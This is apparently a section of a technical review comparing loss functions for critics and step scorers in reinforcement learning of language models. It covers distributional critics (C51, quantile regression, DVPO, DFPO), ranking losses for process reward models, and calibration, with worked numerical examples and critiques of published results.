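The weights an HL-Gauss critic predicts do not necessarily match the distribution of returns. Suppose the next prefix leads to success half the time. A bootstrapped target keeps only the mean, 0.5, and HL-Gauss spreads it over neighbouring bins, as if most attempts earned about half the reward. A distributional critic would predict the same mean but put half its weight on 0 and half on 1, the two returns that can actually occur.

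The two approaches are nearly the same with Monte Carlo targets, because a critic trained on observed returns of 0 and 1 learns a blurred version of their true distribution. Distributional methods aim to learn the whole distribution accurately, even when they bootstrap, and some of them use more of it than the mean.

### C51

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced C51 in 2017 and named it after its 51 bins. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes the method as predicting probabilities for a fixed set of return values, called atoms. To build a target, C51 takes the distribution predicted at the next prefix and moves every atom $z_i$ to

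$$r_t + \gamma z_i$$

The moved atoms usually land between the fixed ones, so a projection step splits each moved atom's probability between the two nearest fixed atoms, as a two-hot target does. The critic then trains on the resulting distribution with cross-entropy.

Suppose the atoms are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and an agent has just earned 0.1 for a valid tool call. With $\gamma = 1$, the update is:

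| Atom | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted at the next prefix | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Target for the current prefix | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

The mean rises by exactly 0.1, but the projection also increases the variance from 0.135 to 0.150, and repeated bootstrapping can increase it further. If the only reward comes at the end and $\gamma$ is 1, the atoms don't move before the last step, so the target at each earlier step is the next prefix's predicted distribution.

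In *Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, Kastner, Rowland and colleagues note that earlier analyses assumed a loss based on the Cramér distance, rather than the Kullback-Leibler loss used in practice. They prove that a modified version of the algorithm converges with the Kullback-Leibler loss, which has the same gradient as cross-entropy.

### Quantile regression

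C51 fixes the return values and learns their probabilities. Quantile regression fixes the probabilities and learns the values, so it needs no preset range. The quantile at level $\tau$ is the value that the return stays at or below with probability $\tau$. To learn it, the critic outputs $\theta$ and trains on

$$\rho_\tau(G-\theta) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(G-\theta) & \text{if } G \ge \theta \\ (1-\tau)\,(\theta-G) & \text{if } G < \theta \end{cases}$$

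At $\tau = 0.9$, the loss for predicting one point too low is nine times the loss for predicting one point too high, so training pushes the output up until only a tenth of returns exceed it.

Suppose an agent's program passes 20 tests with probability 0.6, 50 with probability 0.2 and 90 with probability 0.2. At $\tau = 0.9$, the average loss is 18 for an output of 20, 9 for an output of 50 and 5 for an output of 90, so the critic learns 90. With five levels, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, it learns 20, 20, 20, 50 and 90, which average to 40, the mean return. The middle level alone would give 20, because the loss at $\tau = 0.5$ is half the absolute error, and minimizing absolute error undervalues rare successes. Averaging over many levels removes most of that bias.

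### What the tails are for

Two prefixes can have the same mean return but different distributions, and which one is better can depend on how the results are used. From one half-written program, the agent always ends up passing 50 of 100 tests. From another, it passes all of them or none with equal probability. Someone who can run eight attempts and keep the best should prefer the second program, since at least one attempt will pass every test 99.6 percent of the time, but may prefer the first program if they have to use the result of a single attempt.

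The tails of the distribution can also be used to correct a critic's errors. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* compares C51 and squared error on control tasks with truncated quantile critics, which drop the two highest quantiles from each critic to reduce overestimation.

But PPO maximizes the expected return, and by that standard the two half-written programs are equally good. Preferring one of them changes the goal, unless the goal itself depends on more than the mean. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, study such a goal. They want a policy that earns a high reward while staying close to a reference model, with a parameter $\eta$ that sets the price of moving away. Instead of changing the reference model's weights, they train a smaller model to predict the distribution $Z(x,y)$ of returns when the reference model continues after token $y$.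 The best policy then chooses tokens in proportion to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim Z(x,y)}\left[e^{z/\eta}\right]$$

The exponential gives extra weight to high returns. In Zhou and colleagues' example, one branch always returns 0.1, while the other returns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The first branch has the higher mean, but the second is random only because the reference model usually chooses badly later on, and a guided policy can choose better. At $\eta = 0.1$, the second branch has a value of 0.70 under the guided policy, compared with 0.1 for the first. A critic that learned only the means would guide the policy toward the first branch.

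### When the return is 1 or 0

That example needs three possible returns. If the only reward is 1 or 0 at the end and there is no discount, the return has a Bernoulli distribution. Its mean $p$ determines the whole distribution, so two prefixes with the same mean can't carry different risks. The quantiles, for example, are 0 at levels up to $1-p$ and 1 above. The exponential average in Zhou and colleagues' formula becomes $1 + p(e^{1/\eta}-1)$, which ranks tokens in the same order as $p$.

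Noisy labels don't change this, because they shift $p$ but the return is still 1 or 0. A discount does, because it makes the return depend on length. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a success is worth 0.90 if it is 100 tokens away and 0.37 if it is 1,000.

A critic's estimate of $p$ can also be uncertain, for example when it can't distinguish a prefix that succeeds one time in ten from one that succeeds nine times in ten. The return distribution doesn't record this uncertainty. An output of 0.5 gives the same distribution whether the critic lacks the information to estimate $p$ or the outcome really is a coin toss. Disagreement within an ensemble of critics might reveal the difference.

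Zhou and colleagues make the same point about binary returns and train on mathematics with ordinary log loss, so this is the "distributional" loss they compare with squared error. With one round of data collection, validation accuracy on GSM8K was 82.3 percent with log loss and 81.4 percent with squared error. On MATH, it was 67.4 and 65.4 percent. These gains are evidence for the Bernoulli likelihood but not for learning a richer distribution. The paper's variance-dependent guarantees also simplify in the binary case, where the critic only has to represent the mean correctly.

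Any benefit from a distributional critic on right-or-wrong tasks may come from a loss that is easier to minimize, from averaging out errors across several output heads, or from reshaping the advantages.

### DVPO under noisy rewards

*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reports gains under noisy rewards. Its critic averages the outputs of three heads, each of which predicts 200 quantiles. The loss has eight terms. The first is quantile regression, and the second repeats it with more weight on low quantiles. Two more fit the averages of the lowest and highest tenths of the quantiles to those of the target. The other four penalize underestimating the mean, a lower tail that is too wide or an upper tail that is too narrow, unwanted curvature in the tails, and disagreement between the heads.

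In the dialogue experiments, the reward came from a learned reward model that made frequent errors. The dialogue model scored 86.26 percent before any reinforcement learning. DVPO raised its average score to 86.79, while PPO lowered it to 85.20 and GRPO lowered it to 28.75.

In the science and mathematics experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on its own answers, each chosen by majority vote among five samples, and many of the chosen answers were wrong. After training on science questions, DVPO averaged 39.63 percent over seven benchmarks and PPO averaged 37.34 percent. About a third of this gap comes from AIME 2024, where DVPO scored 56.67 percent and PPO scored 51.67 percent. That test has 30 problems and the scores are multiples of one sixtieth, so the difference is probably three answers out of 60.

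The science and mathematics rewards came from comparing an answer with the voted label. If the reward was only that comparison, the return was binary, and its mean determined its whole distribution. DVPO's larger gain over PPO would then have come on the tasks where the distribution held no more information than the mean.

### Subtracting quantile by quantile

DVPO also extends GAE to distributions. It applies the usual recursion to each quantile level separately, subtracting the current prefix's tenth quantile from the next prefix's tenth quantile, and so on. But the quantiles of a difference are not in general the differences of the quantiles. Suppose a good step raises the half-written solution's chance of success from 0.25 to 0.5, and the critic uses eight quantiles:

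| Quantile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Before the step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The values in the last row fall as the quantile level rises, so they can't be quantiles. Their mean is still correct, and DVPO passes only the mean to the policy. This mean equals the ordinary GAE advantage computed from the critic's mean values, because the recursion uses only addition and multiplication by constants. The policy update is therefore the same as in PPO, and the distribution can affect it only by changing how well the critic learns those mean values.

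The critic's own targets are a bigger problem, because DVPO compares each predicted quantile only with the target quantile at the same level. Suppose $\lambda = 0$, and the next step leads three times in four to a prefix with a value of 0.2 and otherwise to certain success. At every level up to 0.8, the target is then 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so quantile regression learns an output of 0 up to level 0.75 and 1 above it. The mean of these outputs is 0.25, but the true value is 0.4. The standard quantile method avoids this error by comparing every predicted quantile with every target quantile.

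At $\lambda = 1$ this error disappears, because every target quantile equals the observed return. But then the two squared-error terms for the tail averages pull both tails towards the mean return, and the term meant to widen the upper tail has no effect, because the target has no spread. At any $\lambda$, the penalty on underestimates also biases predictions upwards when targets are noisy, because it raises even a correct prediction after a success and does nothing after a failure.

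*DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the subtraction but replaces the fixed quantiles with a network that turns random noise into samples of the return. Its convergence proof assumes a discount below 1 and a target that mixes distributions, but the algorithm averages quantiles instead. Suppose one distribution always gives a return of 0 and another always gives 1. Mixing them equally gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, while averaging their quantiles always gives 0.5. The mean is the same, but averaging the quantiles removes all the risk that the method was meant to learn.

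### The distribution and the added terms

DVPO's most useful ablation starts with quantile regression and adds the other terms in stages. These are the averages after training on science questions:

| Critic | Average accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| PPO's scalar critic | 37.34 |
| Quantile regression alone | 36.63 |
| Adding agreement between heads | 38.02 |
| Adding tail averages | 38.42 |
| Adding the penalty on underestimates | 38.65 |
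| Adding tail spread and curvature | 39.63 |

Quantile regression alone did worse than PPO, so DVPO's advantage depends on the added terms. The largest single gain came from making the heads agree, which any ensemble of critics could do without predicting distributions. No experiment added comparable terms to several scalar critics, so we can't tell from the ablation whether the later gains needed quantiles.

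One possible reason for the weak start is that DVPO uses the Huber version of quantile regression, which squares errors below a threshold. With the usual threshold of 1 and returns between 0 and 1, every error is squared, and the outputs are no longer quantiles. With Monte Carlo targets, their average would be about 0.32 instead of 0.25 for the half-written solution, and about 0.12 instead of 0.05 for a prefix that succeeds one time in 20.

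The DFPO paper includes a similar ablation, in which the distributional loss alone scored 37.35 percent, almost the same as PPO's 37.34. This is not independent confirmation, because the scores match those of DVPO's quantile regression on six of the seven benchmarks, all except AIME. Both sets of scores probably come from the same trained model, with the AIME test repeated. The DFPO paper also reports 37.18 percent for the untrained model on these benchmarks, while the DVPO paper reported 34.64, a difference larger than DVPO's lead over PPO.

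DVPO's lead also depends on its settings. Its average fell below PPO's in two variants, to 37.02 percent with 50 quantiles instead of 200 and to 36.97 percent with the tail terms covering 5 percent of the quantiles instead of 10. If the researchers chose the best settings on the same benchmarks, some of the reported gain is luck.

The dialogue results in the DFPO paper are more favourable. After 1,000 training steps, DFPO scored 87.31 percent, while PPO had fallen to 61.55 percent. Preventing such a collapse is useful, but the published ablation covers the science task, so it doesn't show which part of DFPO kept the dialogue model stable.

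### Reshaped advantages

Two other systems apply distributional critics to language models. *DisPPO*, from 2026, uses quantile regression in PPO and reports gains on mathematics, database queries, multi-step tool use and preference training, with a small training overhead. It argues that a single score hides the very different outcomes that a partial answer may lead to. This could be true for preference scores, but it isn't for a single right-or-wrong reward, where a score of 0.5 already tells us that the answer has an even chance of being right or wrong.

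*Beyond Scalar Critics*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, reports an overall improvement of 24.1 percent over PPO on mathematics with DistRLVR, which predicts both bins and quantiles. DistRLVR also diversifies the critic's targets and amplifies advantages in the tails of the predicted distribution. Unlike DVPO's averaging, this amplification changes the policy update directly, so the total improvement can't be credited to the critic's loss.

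Reshaping advantages can improve training even without a critic. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average reward in group-based training with a quantile of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses are right, the quantile at level 0.4 is 0, so the right responses get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get 0. With the average as the baseline, they would get +0.75 and -0.25. On easy prompts the quantile is 1, and only the wrong responses get a nonzero advantage. Wu and colleagues report that about 80 percent of responses have zero advantage under this method, and that accuracy improved for two Qwen3 models. The method uses only the group's rewards, so a similar gain from a distributional method need not mean that its critic has learned anything new.

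### Where returns are richer

A learned return distribution can contain more information than its mean when the reward includes credit for each test passed, bonuses or penalties for tool calls, or a score from a reward model. A fair test would use such rewards and compare a distributional critic with a scalar critic that has the same number of heads, keeping the policy update the same for both. A second comparison could let the policy use the tails of the distribution.

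Using the tails safely also requires knowing what causes the spread in returns. Zhou and colleagues' formula assumes that the same action from the same prefix always has the same immediate result. This is true when a model only adds tokens to a text, but it can fail when an agent uses tools. Suppose an agent chooses between a sure return of 0.1 and a tool that, purely by luck, gives a return of 1 5% of the time and 0 otherwise. At $\eta = 0.1$, the formula again gives the tool a value of 0.70, but its expected return is 0.05 and no later choice can improve the odds.

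## The case for ranking losses

Distributional critics predict more than the mean return, whereas a scorer trained with a ranking loss predicts only which candidates are better than others. That may be enough to choose the next step of a solution, and it is often easier to establish which of two steps is better than to establish the value of each.

Suppose one step leads to a right answer with probability 0.8 and an alternative with probability 0.2, and we estimate each probability from four continuations. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2, so it is a rough target for regression. Yet the two estimates are in the wrong order only 1 percent of the time and tie another 5 percent. But if the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the estimates are in the wrong order 26 percent of the time and tie about as often. Ranking avoids most of the noise only when the candidates are far apart,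 so designers often select pairs with a large gap.

Squared error and log loss average out random noise, so systematic errors are a better reason to use a ranking loss. For example, a tree search spends most of its continuations on branches that already look promising, which distorts its estimates. More data of the same kind would not remove the distortion, but the estimates may still rank good steps above bad ones.

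### Pairwise and Plackett-Luce losses

The usual loss for pairs comes from the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. If a scorer gives candidates $a$ and $b$ the scores $r_a$ and $r_b$, then, as *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) sets out, the predicted probability that $a$ is better and the loss when it is better are

$$P(a \succ b)=\sigma(r_a-r_b) \qquad\qquad L=-\log\sigma(r_a-r_b)$$

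where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. This is log loss applied to the difference between two scores. If the better step scores 1.0 and the worse one 0.5, the predicted probability is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. The gradient raises the better score and lowers the worse one with equal force, 0.38. With the scores swapped, the loss is 0.97 and the force is 0.62.

A ranking loss on raw outcomes can also recover how much better one step is than another, on the log-odds scale. Suppose two candidate steps for the half-written solution have values of 0.5 and 0.25. We continue each one once and keep the pair only if exactly one attempt succeeds. The better step wins three quarters of the kept pairs, so the average loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_a-r_b)=0.75$. This corresponds to a score gap of 1.10, which is the difference between the log-odds of the two values. If the labels instead make the same step win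 every time, training keeps pushing the scores apart, as log loss does with memorized outcomes.

*Rewarding DINO* (2026), which learns rewards for robots, leaves tied pairs out of training so that the loss doesn't force their scores to be equal. It also notes that the pairwise loss lets each task use its own reward scale.

The Plackett-Luce model extends the pairwise loss to longer rankings. It picks the best candidate with a softmax over all the scores, then the next best with a softmax over the rest, and so on. For three steps in the order $a$, $b$, $c$, the likelihood is

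$$\frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}+e^{r_c}}\cdot\frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_b}+e^{r_c}}$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the two factors are 0.67 and 0.73, the likelihood is 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. With two candidates, the loss reduces to the pairwise loss.

### The Process Q-value Model

To use a longer ranking, one has to know the right order. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, derived one for the steps of a single solution. They define $Q$ as the log-odds of reaching the right answer after a step. Their theorem gives the order

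$$Q_{w_{\text{last}}}<\dots<Q_{w_1}\ll Q_0<Q_{c_1}<\dots<Q_{c_{\text{last}}}$$

where $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are the correct steps in sequence, $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are the wrong ones, and $Q_0$ is the value before the first step. Each further correct step raises the value, each further wrong step lowers it, and a large gap separates the two groups.

The proof assumes an ideal policy that, after correct work, is much more likely to write a correct next step than a wrong one. It also assumes that success is more likely from correct work than from wrong work. Suppose the next step is correct nine times in ten, and the probability of success is 0.8 after a correct step and 0.1 after a wrong one. The value before the step is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$. A correct step raises it by 0.07 and a wrong one lowers it by 0.63, which explains the large gap.

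This argument treats all correct steps at the same position as equally good. But valid algebra that makes no progress toward the answer lowers the value, so the theorem's order can be wrong for a particular solution even if it holds on average. Li and Li checked the order using averages. For 256 solutions, they had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, as a stand-in for the ideal policy, continue each solution 32 times from successive steps. Average success rates were generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones, and they rose as correct steps accumulated.

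Li and Li's scorer, the Process Q-value Model, trains on a modified Plackett-Luce loss:

$$L=-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t=0}^{|C|}\log\frac{e^{Q_{c_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t}e^{Q_{c_q}}+\sum_{w\in W}e^{Q_w+\zeta}}$$

$C$ and $W$ are the sets of correct and wrong steps, $c_0$ is the start of the solution, and $Q_0$ is fixed at 0. The loss compares each correct step's score with those of the earlier correct steps and every wrong step. It adds the margin $\zeta$ to the wrong steps' scores, which keeps the loss high until they are far below the correct step's score. With one correct step scored at 1 and one wrong step at -1, the correct step's loss term is 0.41 without a margin and 2.17 with a margin of 4.

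The loss ignores the order among wrong steps because their labels are unreliable. The data set, Math-Shepherd, labels a step correct if any of several sampled completions reaches the right answer, and labels everything after the first wrong step as wrong. With eight completions, a step from which each completion has a 5 percent chance of success would be labeled correct about a third of the time. Using the full theoretical order, which also ranks the wrong steps, usually lowered accuracy.

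For the main test, a language model wrote 128 solutions to each problem and the scorer picked one, judging each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The percentages of right answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, were:

| Solutions from | Log loss | Ranking, margin 4 | Ranking, no margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 42.0 | 44.6 | 36.4 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 37.0 | 39.0 | 28.0 |
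| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 39.8 | 47.8 | 46.6 |

Without a margin, ranking did clearly worse than log loss on two of the three sets of solutions. Those runs used only the shorter training examples, but the same restriction barely affected the runs with a margin of 4. The margin, which adds information about the size of the gap, seems to have mattered as much as the ranking.

Li and Li highlight a gain of 11.6 points, from 39.8 to 51.4 percent, on the Llama solutions. They used a margin of 2 for this result, but that margin did slightly worse than log loss on the other two sets. With the margin fixed at 4, the average gain was 3.4 points across these three tests and three more on easier problems. When the scorer guided a beam search, ranking also did better by about 5 points with each of two policies.

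In one worked example, a seven-step solution has its first error in step 4. Passed through a sigmoid, the ranking scorer's output falls from 0.48 to 0.004 at that step, while the log-loss scorer's falls only from 0.85 to 0.63, so the ranking scorer marks the error much more clearly. But before the sigmoid, the ranking scorer's scores for the three correct steps are all slightly below 0, the score fixed for the start, although under the theorem they should score above it.

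### Preference pairs from tree search

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, ranked alternative next steps instead of successive ones. Their system solves mathematics problems by tree search, in which a policy proposes several next steps, a scorer evaluates them, and each completed solution updates the Q-values of the steps that led to it. Even after many updates, Guan and colleagues considered the Q-values too imprecise to separate a good step from a slightly better one, but reliable enough to separate good steps from bad.

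rStar-Math uses Q-values only to choose pairs for training its scorer, called a process preference model. At each step in a solution, it takes the two candidates with the highest Q-values, which must lead to a right answer, and the two with the lowest, which must lead to a wrong one. These form four pairs for the pairwise logistic loss, all sharing the same earlier steps. For the final step, it compares whole solutions, because identical earlier work rarely leads to different answers. A hyperbolic tangent keeps the model's output between -1 and 1, so two scores can differ by at most 2.

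As a comparison, they trained another scorer on the Q-values themselves with squared error, using the same final-round data. Both scorers guided the same policy's search:

| Test | Squared error | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 88.2 | 89.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| Olympiad Bench | 62.9 | 65.3 |
| College Math | 57.6 | 59.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Gaokao English 2023 | 79.5 | 80.5 |

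Preference pairs scored higher on all seven tests, by 1.7 points on average. The AIME and AMC differences are one problem each, so most of the evidence comes from the larger tests. The comparison supports ranking over squared error on noisy search estimates, but it did not test log loss on the same Q-values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

### Matched steps in PRISM

Imbalanced labels are another reason to train on pairs. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73.1 percent of steps in PRM800K, a widely used set of human step labels, are correct, although only 14.2 percent of whole solutions are. A scorer trained on such data with log loss can lower its loss by assigning higher probabilities to "correct". On the PRMBench benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong open step scorer, accepted 95.4 percent of the correct steps but also 69.3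 percent of the wrong ones.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that these false positives do more harm than rejected correct steps. Suppose a quarter of sampled solutions are correct, and a yes-or-no scorer accepts all of them along with 69 percent of the wrong ones. Picking at random among the accepted solutions gives a correct answer 33 percent of the time, however many solutions we sample. If the scorer accepts only correct solutions but rejects some of them, sampling more makes up for the rejections.

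Agrawal and colleagues' method, PRISM, continues training an existing step scorer on pairs of next steps, one correct and one wrong, that follow the same prefix. Its step-contrastive loss is the pairwise logistic loss on the two scores. Every pair has one step of each kind, which removes the imbalance. PRM800K provided about 26,000 pairs. They raised this to about 220,000 by also taking later steps from the same solution and treating them as wrong next steps, because they come too early when placed right after the prefix.

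Those extra pairs are better suited to training a model that scores how orderly the reasoning is than to training a value model. If the policy skips straight to a correct root of the equation, it probably becomes more likely to reach the right answer, yet the label ranks that step below the ordinary next step.

PRISM then trains on easy pairs before hard ones, judging difficulty by how far apart the existing scorer places them. It leaves out pairs that the scorer ranks the wrong way round, treating them as too unstable to learn from. These pairs include some of the clearest cases of the overcrediting that PRISM is meant to correct, so its improvement has to come from widening the score gaps in pairs the scorer already ranked correctly.

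Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the case against log loss with a correct step scored at 0.85 and a subtly wrong one at 0.80. The order is already right, but the log loss on the wrong step is still 1.61 and pushes its score strongly towards 0, which may also suppress the sound reasoning that the two steps share. The pairwise loss only widens the gap between the two scores. The example is more an objection to hard labels than to log loss. If the policy would usually correct the mistake, the wrong step's true value might be 0.80, and a soft label would leave the score unchanged.

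One simulation compared two identical networks trained on the same matched pairs, one with log loss on each step's label and the other with the pairwise loss. The pairwise network stayed significantly more accurate at ordering pairs as the difference between the two scores approached zero. This shows an advantage in ordering, which the pairwise loss trains directly, but the test did not measure the accuracy of the scores themselves.

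The results on PRMBench are more informative:

| Training added to the Qwen scorer | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Log loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 12.7% |

PRISM's average accuracy on correct and wrong steps rose from 63.0 to 70.1 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for log loss with the larger set of pairs. At other acceptance thresholds, PRISM also had the better trade-off between accepting wrong steps and rejecting correct ones. It therefore did more than lower all its scores, which would also reduce the first error but increase the second. Part of its lead over log loss may come from the ordering of the training data, but in a separate comparison on identical data, the pairwise loss reduced false positives to 61.8 percent, while log loss reduced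 them to 67.3 percent.

PRISM improved guided search and selection among finished solutions on mathematics and coding tests, but its results were mixed in two other uses. ProcessBench tests whether a scorer can find the first wrong step, using an F1 score that balances performance on flawed and flawless solutions. With PRISM, this score rose by 0.6 points on the GSM8K problems but fell by 0.2 on MATH and 1.9 on OlympiadBench. When the scorers supplied rewards for GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, PRISM raised GSM8K accuracy from 31.2 to 42.5 percent and MATH-500 accuracy from 14.2 to 15.8 percent, but results on two harder tests got slightly worse.

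### Three losses on one architecture

The most direct comparison of losses comes from a paper about something else. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, proposed reading a solution backwards as well as forwards, which helps to judge a finished solution but is impossible for a critic in the middle of one. Their forward-only baselines, however, are ordinary step scorers trained on Math-Shepherd with binary cross-entropy, squared error or Li and Li's ranking loss with a margin of 4. The table gives the percentage of right answers when each scorer chose among 8 to 128 solutions, averaged over two test sets and three sources of solutions:

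| Base model | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-Math-1B | 34.1 | 36.4 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.7 | 48.0 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.0 |

Ranking beat cross-entropy with every base model, which agrees with Li and Li's results. But it beat squared error by only 0.2 points overall and lost to it with the largest model. In Li and Li's MATH500 tests with 128 solutions, squared error on the same kind of right-or-wrong labels did worse than cross-entropy. Each result also comes from a single training seed, so differences of a point or two between losses may not be reliable.

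Zhang and colleagues also tested the Qwen-based scorers on ProcessBench. Cross-entropy had a higher F1 score than ranking on three of the four problem sets and averaged 28.7 against 23.8. This task requires an absolute judgment, because the scorer must decide whether a solution contains any error at all, and knowing which step is the worst is not enough to decide that.

### The missing constant

Adding the same number to both scores in a pair doesn't change their difference, so it doesn't change the loss. The data therefore can't determine that number. Agrawal and colleagues show this by rewriting the pairwise loss in terms of the pair's average score and the gap between the two scores, and finding that the derivative with respect to the average is zero.

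Suppose one problem has two candidate steps with values of 0.5 and 0.25, and an easier problem has two with values of 0.9 and 0.75. Both pairs have a log-odds gap of 1.10, so a scorer that outputs 1.10 and 0 for each pair fits the comparisons perfectly. A sigmoid would turn these scores into 0.75 and 0.5, which are wrong for both problems. The scores also don't show that the worse step on the easier problem is more likely to succeed than the better step on the harder one.

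When every pair shares a prefix, as nearly all do in rStar-Math and PRISM, each prefix can also have its own constant, so the loss doesn't determine how the score should change from one step to the next within a solution. PPO needs that change to assign credit between neighbouring tokens. In practice, a network that scores similar text similarly will keep the constants from varying wildly, and PRISM starts from a scorer that had already learned absolute scores. Li and Li's loss does compare successive steps, and fixing $Q_0$ at 0 removes the free constant. But it also gives every problem the same starting score, equivalent to a 50 percent chance of success, however hard the problem is.

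rStar-Math's search itself uses more than order. It takes the preference model's score as a step's initial value and then adds 1 for each right answer and -1 for each wrong one. A constant added to every score would make untried steps look better relative to steps with many recorded results.

Discarding the constant can also be an advantage. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analysed reward data in which each prompt may add its own disturbance to the scores of all its responses, as when a judge grades one topic harshly. They compared ordinary squared error with a squared loss on differences:

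$$\left[(f_a-f_b)-(r_a-r_b)\right]^2$$

Here $f$ is the predicted score and $r$ is the observed reward. The disturbance cancels in $r_a-r_b$, so a model too simple to represent it can still learn which response is better. Lee and colleagues proved that neither loss is always better for a model that predicts a weighted sum of fixed features. Differencing removes the bias the disturbance causes, but it can increase the variance of the estimate if that bias is small and the responses to a prompt have similar features.

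Under RLVR, the part of the return shared by all responses to a prompt mostly reflects the difficulty of the problem. This part is a nuisance for a tool that only chooses between responses, but a critic has to predict it because it is part of the value.

### Margins, pointwise terms and later calibration

Defenders of ranking have several ways to give the scores numerical meaning. One is a margin, which sets how far apart the scores of right and wrong steps should be, but not their absolute level. A margin can also distort the gaps between scores. The pairwise loss on raw outcomes recovers true differences in log-odds, whereas a margin of 4 favours the same large gap whether a mistake is fatal or one the policy would probably correct.

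Adding a pointwise loss to a ranking loss fixes the overall level of the scores. If the pairs come from raw outcomes, the same scores can minimize both log loss and the ranking loss, because log loss recovers each step's log-odds and the pairwise loss recovers their differences. With a large margin, or with pairs chosen so that the same step always wins, the two losses favor different scores, so their relative weight matters.

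*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) used such a mixture to train a language model that judges whole responses. The judge writes a helpfulness score for each of two responses and picks the better one. It earns 4 points for the right choice and loses points for errors in the two scores and in the difference between them. In 78 percent of groups, all the sampled judgments chose the same response and so earned the same reward for the choice. The penalty for score errors could still differ between judgments, which kept those groups useful for training.

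The remaining option is to train for order first, then calibrate by fitting a curve from scores to observed success rates. In the two-problem example, a score of 1.10 corresponds to a value of 0.5 on one problem and 0.9 on the other, and a score of 0 corresponds to 0.25 and 0.75. If both problems are equally common, the fitted curve outputs 0.7 for a score of 1.10 and 0.5 for a score of 0. Its expected calibration error is zero, but every prediction is off by 0.2 or 0.25. A single curve can correct the overall scale of the scores, but it can't correct for a constant that differs between problems.

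Some calibration tests do not detect this problem. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) checked Bradley-Terry reward models on sets of four responses, treating the scores as probabilities that each response is the best. Those probabilities depend only on score differences, so a reward model can pass such a test even if an arbitrary constant is added to its scores on each prompt. Estimating the constants requires attempts at each problem. Group-based training already produces several attempts per prompt, and their average success rate could be used to estimate the constant, while the ranking scorer supplies the differences between steps.

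## The case that the loss is not the main limit

Some researchers think critics have bigger problems than their loss, which would limit how much a better loss can help. They argue that a critic cannot work out the value in a single reading, that it cannot keep up with a value that changes, or that an inaccurate critic adds more noise to policy training than it removes.

### Can one pass compute the value?

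A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can compute in sequence before it outputs a value, however long the prefix is. Some values depend on a long chain of steps. For example, a half-written program might pass its test only if a loop ends on an even number after a thousand iterations, each using the result of the last. A model that writes out its working can follow the loop, but a model that must answer at once would need a shortcut, and there may not be one.

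*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses complexity theory to argue that the loss is not the main limit. A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable in a fixed number of parallel steps. Some value functions are as hard to compute as anything in P, the class solvable in polynomial time, and most theorists believe that P is larger than TC⁰. A transformer that writes enough reasoning first can solve everything in P. If the argument applies, no loss can make a one-pass critic exact, because bins and probabilities are computed in the same single pass. But the proof uses specially constructed tasks, so it doesn't show that the values of ordinary mathematics solutions are this hard to compute, or that a one-pass critic can't approximate them usefully.

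To test the idea, Shan and colleagues froze Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy and trained ordinary critics of five sizes, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, using ten random seeds per size. They compared the critics' predictions with success rates measured from 16 continuations of each of 14,190 prefixes. The average error was similar at every size but varied sharply between seeds.

All these critics had a scalar output and trained with squared error, and none used log loss or cross-entropy over bins. The variation between seeds is a good reason to try these losses. A limit on what the architecture can compute should hold back every seed, so when some seeds do much better than others, the weaker runs have often failed to learn predictions that the network could make. The main benefit claimed for cross-entropy is that it makes optimization easier.

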